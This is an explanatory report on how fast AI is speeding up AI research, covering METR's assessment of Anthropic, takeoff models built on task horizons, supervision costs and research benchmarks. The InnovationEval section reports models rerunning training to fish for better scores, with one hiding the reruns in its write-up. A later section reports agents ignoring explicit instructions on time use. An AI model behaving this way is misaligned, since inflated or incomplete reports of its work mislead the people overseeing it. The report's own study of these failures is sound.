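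METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

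Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later progress look faster. The index may also have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Most of the METR team concluded from this and other evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it's uncertain how far the result applies to more complex work.

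Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the acceleration in its system cards from 1.5 or more to about 1.7. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of that report, and METR calculated from the figures in it that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

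### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If we apply that share to the extra progress, AI alone makes Anthropic's models improve about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

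*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI's share is below 50%. Companies use computing power to train their main models and to run experiments on how to train them. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli's estimate counts the resulting progress as an effect of computing power rather than of AI.

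The disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, AI indirectly caused the resulting progress. But AI couldn't have produced it alone, so another company with the same models and a smaller budget would speed up less. Tadepalli uses Anthropic's incentive to expand its research computing to infer how much it did so, which makes the 50% uncertain too.

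Readers can't check METR's 80% because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which would help separate AI's contribution from other causes.

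METR kept control of its conclusions and has criticised Anthropic's reports before, so there is good reason to take its judgment seriously. But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The public benchmark data alone support some acceleration, but they don't show whether it is closer to 1.1 or 3.

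If computing power also limits researchers, their productivity would have to rise much more than twofold to produce a twofold overall acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts that gain at perhaps tenfold, close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported in October. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times covers only coding agents in the second quarter. For both figures to be right, productivity would have had to rise very fast over the summer, unless AI was already helping a lot with work other than coding.

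### Anthropic's gains compared with growth in horizons

Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level, a 3.2-fold increase in about six months. Horizons that double every 3.6 months also grow 3.2-fold in six months. A forecast that code output would grow in step with horizons would have been right for those two quarters.

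The match is worse for research than for code, and worse still for better models. The table shows this using the exponent k from the previous section.

| Measure | Period | Growth in the measure | Growth in horizons on trend | Exponent (k) | Increase for each doubling of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code per person | Late 2025 to mid-2026 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Research per person, if half the time went to coding | Late 2025 to mid-2026 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 41% |
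| Pace of model improvement, counting AI's 80% share | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.7 | 10 | 0.23 | 17% |

The exponent in the middle row is close to the one from METR's pilot, which was 0.55 if Fable 5's horizon was 2.9 times that of Opus 4.6. Wordy code doesn't change the row's exponent if the code was equally wordy at the start and end of the period. A growing share of barely useful code would lower it. Heavier use of AI would also lower it, because some of the growth in output would then have happened without better models.

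The bottom row is similar to the 0.21 to 0.27 from METR's trials with developers, but it measures something different. METR's 1.7 is an average over a year in which AI was improving, so the pace at the end was probably higher. The row also assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is at most half, the exponent is no more than 0.16.

Anthropic's earlier figures are a reason not to use any fixed exponent. At the old doubling time of seven months, horizons doubled about seven times between the start of 2021 and the end of 2024, while code per engineer stayed the same. Models that could complete tasks of a few minutes didn't save enough time to show up in the totals. A forecaster who relied on that record in 2024 would have expected no gain from the next few doublings and missed the eightfold rise.

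Some well-informed people did expect too little. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. The growth of horizons was stronger evidence for large gains than METR's first developer trial was against them.

At an AI company, faster research also makes horizons grow faster. If AI helps Anthropic's researchers build better models sooner, horizons and research speed will rise together even if each doubling of the horizon increases researchers' output only modestly.

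## How takeoff models turn task horizons into research speed

Takeoff models forecast how fast AI progress accelerates once AI contributes to AI research. A model that starts from task horizons uses the trend in horizons to predict when an AI system will be able to do all of a company's coding. In the model, that system speeds up researchers, which makes research faster, and horizons then grow faster too.

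Each of the three models below either uses an assumed speedup for some future milestone or extrapolates from an estimate of today's speedup. None calculates how much time people spend handing work to AI, checking it and repairing it.

### How a horizon becomes a date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. One method in its timelines model extended METR's horizon trend until it reached a length that the forecasters thought sufficient for a "superhuman coder", an AI system that could do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. They separately estimated that such a system would make algorithmic progress about five times as fast. For the years before that, when humans would still supervise the work, the model interpolated smoothly between a small estimated present-day speedup and the fivefold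 one. The horizon therefore determined when the fivefold speedup arrived but not how large it was.

The model's forecast for the superhuman coder was December 2028, according to a later update by the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, expected it in 2030. Both dates are later than in the scenario, where coding is fully automated by early 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year.

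Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. At that pace, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027. But in the group's August 2026 assessment, AI's speedup of research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

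The group's current AI Futures Model dates from December 2025. Its main milestone is the automated coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. (Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.)

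The speedup comes from another part of the model, which divides coding into many tasks of different difficulty. The share of tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and people concentrate on the rest. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of about a third, close to the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software production. The curve levels off slightly above 100%, so AI can eventually do all the coding.

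### Why the date is so uncertain

The AI Futures Project has acknowledged two serious problems with using horizons this way. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. And people disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the one before.

There is a good argument that doublings of the task horizon must eventually get easier. An AI system that could do everything people can do, however long it took them, would have an infinite horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite. But we can't tell from this argument when doublings will start to get easier. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa pointed out that there is little data on this, and that changing this one assumption could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

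A simplified calculation shows why it matters so much. If the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes g times as long as the one before, then n doublings take:

time = d × (1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

Suppose horizons are now 40 hours and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. Ten doublings would bring them to about 20 working years, and 15 doublings to about 650.

| Length of each doubling compared with the previous one | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 15 doublings |
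|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 16 months | 17 months |
| 10% shorter | 23 months | 29 months |
| The same | 36 months | 54 months |
| 10% longer | 57 months | 114 months |

If each doubling of the task horizon takes 20% less time than the one before, the horizon an automated coder needs hardly matters, because the last five doublings take only about a month. If each takes 10% more time, the same five doublings take nearly five years. The AI Futures Model applies this assumption to the effective compute each doubling requires rather than to months, but the effect is similar.

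### Replacing horizons with measured uplift

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the date of the automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. The other, which the forecasters trust most, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. In its simplest form, the gain from AI (the uplift u minus one) doubles at a constant rate:

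time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((u at automated coder − 1) / (u today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain then has to double about 4.2 times, which takes 21 months and puts the automated coder around May 2028. The next table changes one of these numbers at a time.

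| Change | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift today is only 1.04 | April 2030 |

The 1.04 figure is METR's estimate for new developers in its second trial, and Kokotajlo treats it as something like a lower bound. Even using this figure moves the date by only two years, so this method is much less sensitive than one based on horizons.

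But the doubling time depends on surveys of Anthropic's staff. They reported an uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4 with Mythos Preview, about seven months apart. On those figures, the gain above 1 would have doubled every two months, or every 3.5 months after correcting for Mythos Preview being unusually strong. The first survey covered heavy users of Claude Code, so the two groups differed.

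The forecasters argue that a constant bias in such surveys wouldn't affect the doubling time. That is true if people overstate the gain (the speedup minus 1) by a constant factor, but not if the factor applies to the speedup itself. Dividing both answers by 1.2 gives speedups of 1.04 and 3.33, which would mean the gain doubled about every five weeks. Dividing them by 1.5, the error in METR's first trial, turns the first speedup into a slowdown.

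Estimates of today's uplift already include the time people spend on supervision, and the extrapolation assumes that this time will keep shrinking. At an uplift of 20, people would have only 5% of the original working time for everything they still do. Specifying and checking alone took 30% in the example of the four-hour task. Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster, considers it plausible that the "epistemics and alignment" of AI systems will be the bottleneck. Halstead thinks the uplift trend may slow if those improve more slowly than technical ability.

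### A model without horizons

Kwa avoided horizons altogether in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model had 33. Two equations describe how fast software improves and how much of AI research AI can do:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is how fast it grows. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β makes further improvements harder to find. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, E is the effective compute at which AI has automated half the tasks, and v is how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows.

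The speedup is the term 1/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of tasks that AI has automated. Automated tasks take no human time, so people divide themselves among the remaining tasks. Kwa assumed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which gives a speedup of 1.33 to 2.

The model has no stage in which a person supervises AI doing a task, so supervision has to count as one of the remaining human tasks. In the eight-hour job example, an agent with an unlimited horizon did half the work and made the worker 1.54 times as fast, which corresponds to an f of 0.35 rather than 0.5.

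Combining the speedup with the S-shaped curve gives a simpler formula:

1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (C × S / E)^v

The gain from AI is therefore a power of effective compute, so if effective compute grows exponentially, the gain does too, as in the AI Futures Project's simple uplift model. The two models differ mainly in how fast the gain grows. Kwa assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. With Kwa's range for v, the gain doubles every five to 14 months. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is at the fast end of that range.

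In Kwa's median simulation, AI automates 99% of AI research in 2032. Kwa chose several assumptions to be conservative, including that AI never automates everything and that its research judgment doesn't improve separately from its coding. After trying variations, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. The case for large speedups within a decade therefore doesn't depend on extrapolating task horizons.

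### From researchers' speed to research speed

To allow for the limits that computing power puts on research, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple rule, which Tadepalli also adopts:

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here means the serial labour speedup, the factor by which each researcher's effective output rises with computing power held fixed. Redwood Research says that at a speedup of four, the company would be equally happy to give up AI and have technical staff who could work four hours in every hour. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both labour and computing power makes research twice as fast. If only labour doubles, research goes 1.46 times as fast.

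The table applies this rule to the earlier example, in which a worker delegates half of an eight-hour job to an agent. Computing power stays fixed.

| Situation | Labour speedup | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-hour horizon | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 64-hour horizon | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited horizon, but the worker still specifies and checks | 1.54 | 1.27 |
| No human time on the delegated half | 2 | 1.46 |

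A 16-fold increase in the horizon makes research 17% faster. From there, an agent that never fails adds only about 3%. Removing the specifying and checking adds another 15%, although the agent is no more reliable than before.

This last gain is modest because people still do the other half of the job. It becomes much larger when AI can do most of the work. The next table assumes the agent never fails and compares a worker who spends 30% of each delegated task's length on supervision with one who spends none.

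| Share of the work delegated | Labour speedup with supervision | Research speed with supervision | Labour speedup without supervision | Research speed without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.54 | 1.27 | 2 | 1.46 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.7 | 10 | 3.5 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 1.9 | 100 | 12.6 |

As long as people have to supervise agents, research can go at most 1.94 times as fast, even if people delegate everything. Research could therefore speed up slowly for years as horizons grow and agents take on more kinds of work, then jump when supervision is no longer needed. Forecasters would overestimate the speedup before the jump if they expected it to keep pace with horizons, and would miss the jump if they extrapolated from the slow years.

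The change might be gradual, because people could stop supervising one kind of work at a time or slowly reduce the time they spend supervising each task. If supervision took 10% of each task's length instead of 30%, research would go 3.4 times as fast with 99% of the work delegated. Companies could also stop checking before it is safe, and the apparent jump in research speed would then include work with undetected errors.

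The largest figure in the table is the least certain. Greenblatt's rule lets research speed up without limit as labour grows, even with a fixed number of chips. In the AI Futures Model, labour and computing power are slightly worse substitutes for each other. With that model's median estimate of substitutability and the same weights, a hundredfold labour speedup would make research 8.5 times as fast instead of 12.6.

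Labour matters even less in Kwa's model, where its exponent is roughly 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in labour makes research only about 2.6 times as fast. The models differ partly because Kwa treats automation like hiring more people, who get in each other's way, while Greenblatt's labour speedup is like making the same people think and work faster. Forecasters who agree about f could therefore still disagree several-fold about research speed.

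### From research speed back to horizons

Faster research speeds up software progress, but horizons also depend on how fast computing power grows. With Kwa's growth rates, software provides about 63% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. If AI makes software research 1.46 times as fast, effective compute grows 1.29 times as fast. If horizons grow in step with effective compute, a doubling time of 3.6 months would fall to 2.8 months. If software research were 12.6 times as fast, it would fall to about two weeks, at least until new ideas became harder to find.

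Companies also have to train new models before they benefit from better methods. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

Cotra works through the same steps in reverse. If AI doubles a company's overall rate of progress while computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three, and assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the labour speedup is the square of the software speedup, or about four to nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore estimates a labour speedup of about ten.

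METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI alone makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under Kwa's growth rates and Greenblatt's rule, this would require a labour speedup of about 3.9, even if good ideas don't become scarcer. A researcher who spends 30% of each task's length on supervision can't work more than 3.33 times as fast. If the estimate is right, Anthropic's researchers probably spend much less time than that on supervision, or AI is also improving the choice of experiments.

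### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other evidence. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their model had made such a result look unlikely. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had implied less than a 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. In August the speedup had been behind the *AI 2027* scenario, but METR's estimate now put it five months ahead.

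All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They define this roughly as an AI researcher good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

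| Method | Forecast for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extrapolate the quality of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the uplift that comes with each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

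The first four methods don't use task horizons. They leave out most of the further acceleration that automation could cause, which is partly why the full model gives an earlier date. The full model's forecast moves later when the forecasters also require an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, because progress can't have been speeding up as quickly under that constraint.

The accuracy of these forecasts depends on the 1.7 figure, which would be lower under Tadepalli's estimate of AI's share. Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and warn that it may contain errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They tried to work out why their model had been wrong but reached no firm answer.

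### The case that long horizons are nearly enough

Some forecasters think that sufficiently long horizons would bring large speedups almost by themselves. In one argument, AI outperforms people on a wide range of tasks, at lengths that should cut the human labour in AI research to a tenth, yet companies still haven't automated that research. That would be strange, because the remaining work would have to differ from every kind of task that researchers had tested.

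Critics can reply that the tests aren't a representative sample of research. Horizons for writing, forecasting or graphic design could look very different from those for METR's tasks. Defenders of the argument accept that they need data from real AI research, but they point out that each new kind of task on which AI does well leaves fewer ways for real research to differ from the tests. This seems right, provided the new tasks include vague ones that nobody can score automatically.

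Kokotajlo makes another argument, which the AI Futures Project calls escape velocity. An automated coder may not need to handle projects that take people decades if it can handle tasks long enough to improve itself quickly, with its horizon always growing faster than the length of the tasks it needs to do next. Lifland doesn't feel he fully understands this reasoning. The argument also assumes that horizons measure the tasks required for the next improvement. If that improvement depends on choosing a good research direction, a longer coding horizon might not help much.

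Forecasts have moved closer to this camp's view since early 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's shifted by a similar amount.

### The case for lasting bottlenecks

Others expect research judgment, experiments or computing power to hold progress back. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) cite work by Erdil and Barnett as one reason to think a shortage of computing power could dampen the acceleration, but still find at least some speedup plausible.

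In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Even if it did, Greenblatt thought full automation of AI research would probably take longer still.

Naam doubts that real-world horizons are as long as takeoff models assume. The *AI 2027* scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times as long as the ones Naam infers from work inside OpenAI, and 114 times as long as Google's. Between June and October, OpenAI's real-world horizon also grew much more slowly than the scenario or METR's chart would predict. If a takeoff model uses horizons that are too long by a constant factor, its dates are too early by the time a fixed number of doublings takes. A widening gap is worse because the model's growth rate is also wrong.

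Even the forecasters who predict the earliest dates allow for bottlenecks that their model leaves out. In August, Halstead gave a 25% chance that bottlenecks would make it take at least six months to get from an automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts.

### Tests of AI as a researcher

Epoch AI's InnovationEval directly tests whether AI can do a complete research project. An agent has to invent a training technique that improves on a strong existing method, and the researchers compare its gain with that of a technique from a recent paper the model has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the first version, the paper's technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

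Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the paper's gain on a generous count, apparently by copying earlier methods, but it made training much slower. Compared at similar training times, it achieved only 15% of the gain.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. People still had to check every result carefully, even though the task had clear metrics.

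Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, yet they didn't match it either. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the technique from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several failed experiments. So the agents had trouble carrying out an existing idea as well as coming up with good ones. But one technique is a very small sample, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have.

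*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a "shadow evaluation", in which agents worked on the research questions of two unpublished papers and the researchers who wrote those papers graded them. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study, the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. When they got negative feedback, they added caveats to their findings and persisted with unpromising ideas. They also ignored explicit instructions about how much time to spend exploring. A supervisor would have had to notice early that the agents were going in the wrong direction, which takes much more expertise than checking whether code runs.

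### The case that horizons understate the change

AI already does well at some kinds of research judgment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on fixed research problems. The model decided what to try, and a separate coding agent ran the experiments, so differences in coding ability didn't matter. The study compared 20 models with the best attempt from a pool of 24 experts on each of eight tasks.

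The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing power for experiments (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Under Greenblatt's rule, a company whose experiments became that much more efficient would do research 1.45 times as fast with no extra labour. This speedup is almost as large as the one from removing all human time on half the job, but a task horizon for coding wouldn't show it.

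Sherburn found that this advantage in computing power had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores showed no such acceleration. A large saving in computing power can correspond to a small gain in the result, as with the times in METR's pilot on a fixed task.

These findings are compatible with InnovationEval, because Sherburn's models had a well-defined problem and a competent coder, while Epoch's agents had to do everything themselves and report their results honestly. A researcher who chooses the problem and lets AI design the experiments could gain a lot well before AI can complete a project unsupervised.

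Cotra thinks the larger effect will come from compounding. If better models speed up the researchers who build the next ones, extrapolating a steady trend measured today would underestimate next year's progress. The simplest extrapolation of METR's estimate would then imply superintelligence within a year. This holds only if each gain in speed produces a further gain large enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A year of data from one company isn't enough to establish that.

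### Measuring research automation directly

Some of these disagreements persist because forecasters have to infer automation from horizons, benchmarks and surveys. The notes on Kwa's simpler model suggest estimating the automated share f from transcripts of real agent use, controlled trials and surveys of staff. Researchers could measure how fast automation spreads as models improve by giving older models the tasks people now give newer ones, and by counting the kinds of work companies automate each year.

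Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and recommend combining them because none is reliable alone. Companies could record how researchers use their time, how much they spend on computing power compared with staff, and which important decisions they leave to AI. If information is too sensitive to publish, they suggest that companies report it confidentially to governments, which could release totals for the industry. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) also proposes a new way to track research automation. Its title refers to O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation.

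Records of how researchers spend their time would be the most useful data for takeoff models. With 99% of the work delegated, research goes 1.9 times as fast with supervision and 12.6 times as fast without it, but the task horizon is the same in both cases. A company that logged the human hours spent on each delegated task could see supervision shrinking before overall progress sped up.

Falling hours could also mean that people stopped checking too soon. Chan and colleagues therefore also suggest re-examining AI-generated research for defects that human reviewers missed. This takes the most effort of the measures they recommend to companies for tracking oversight.
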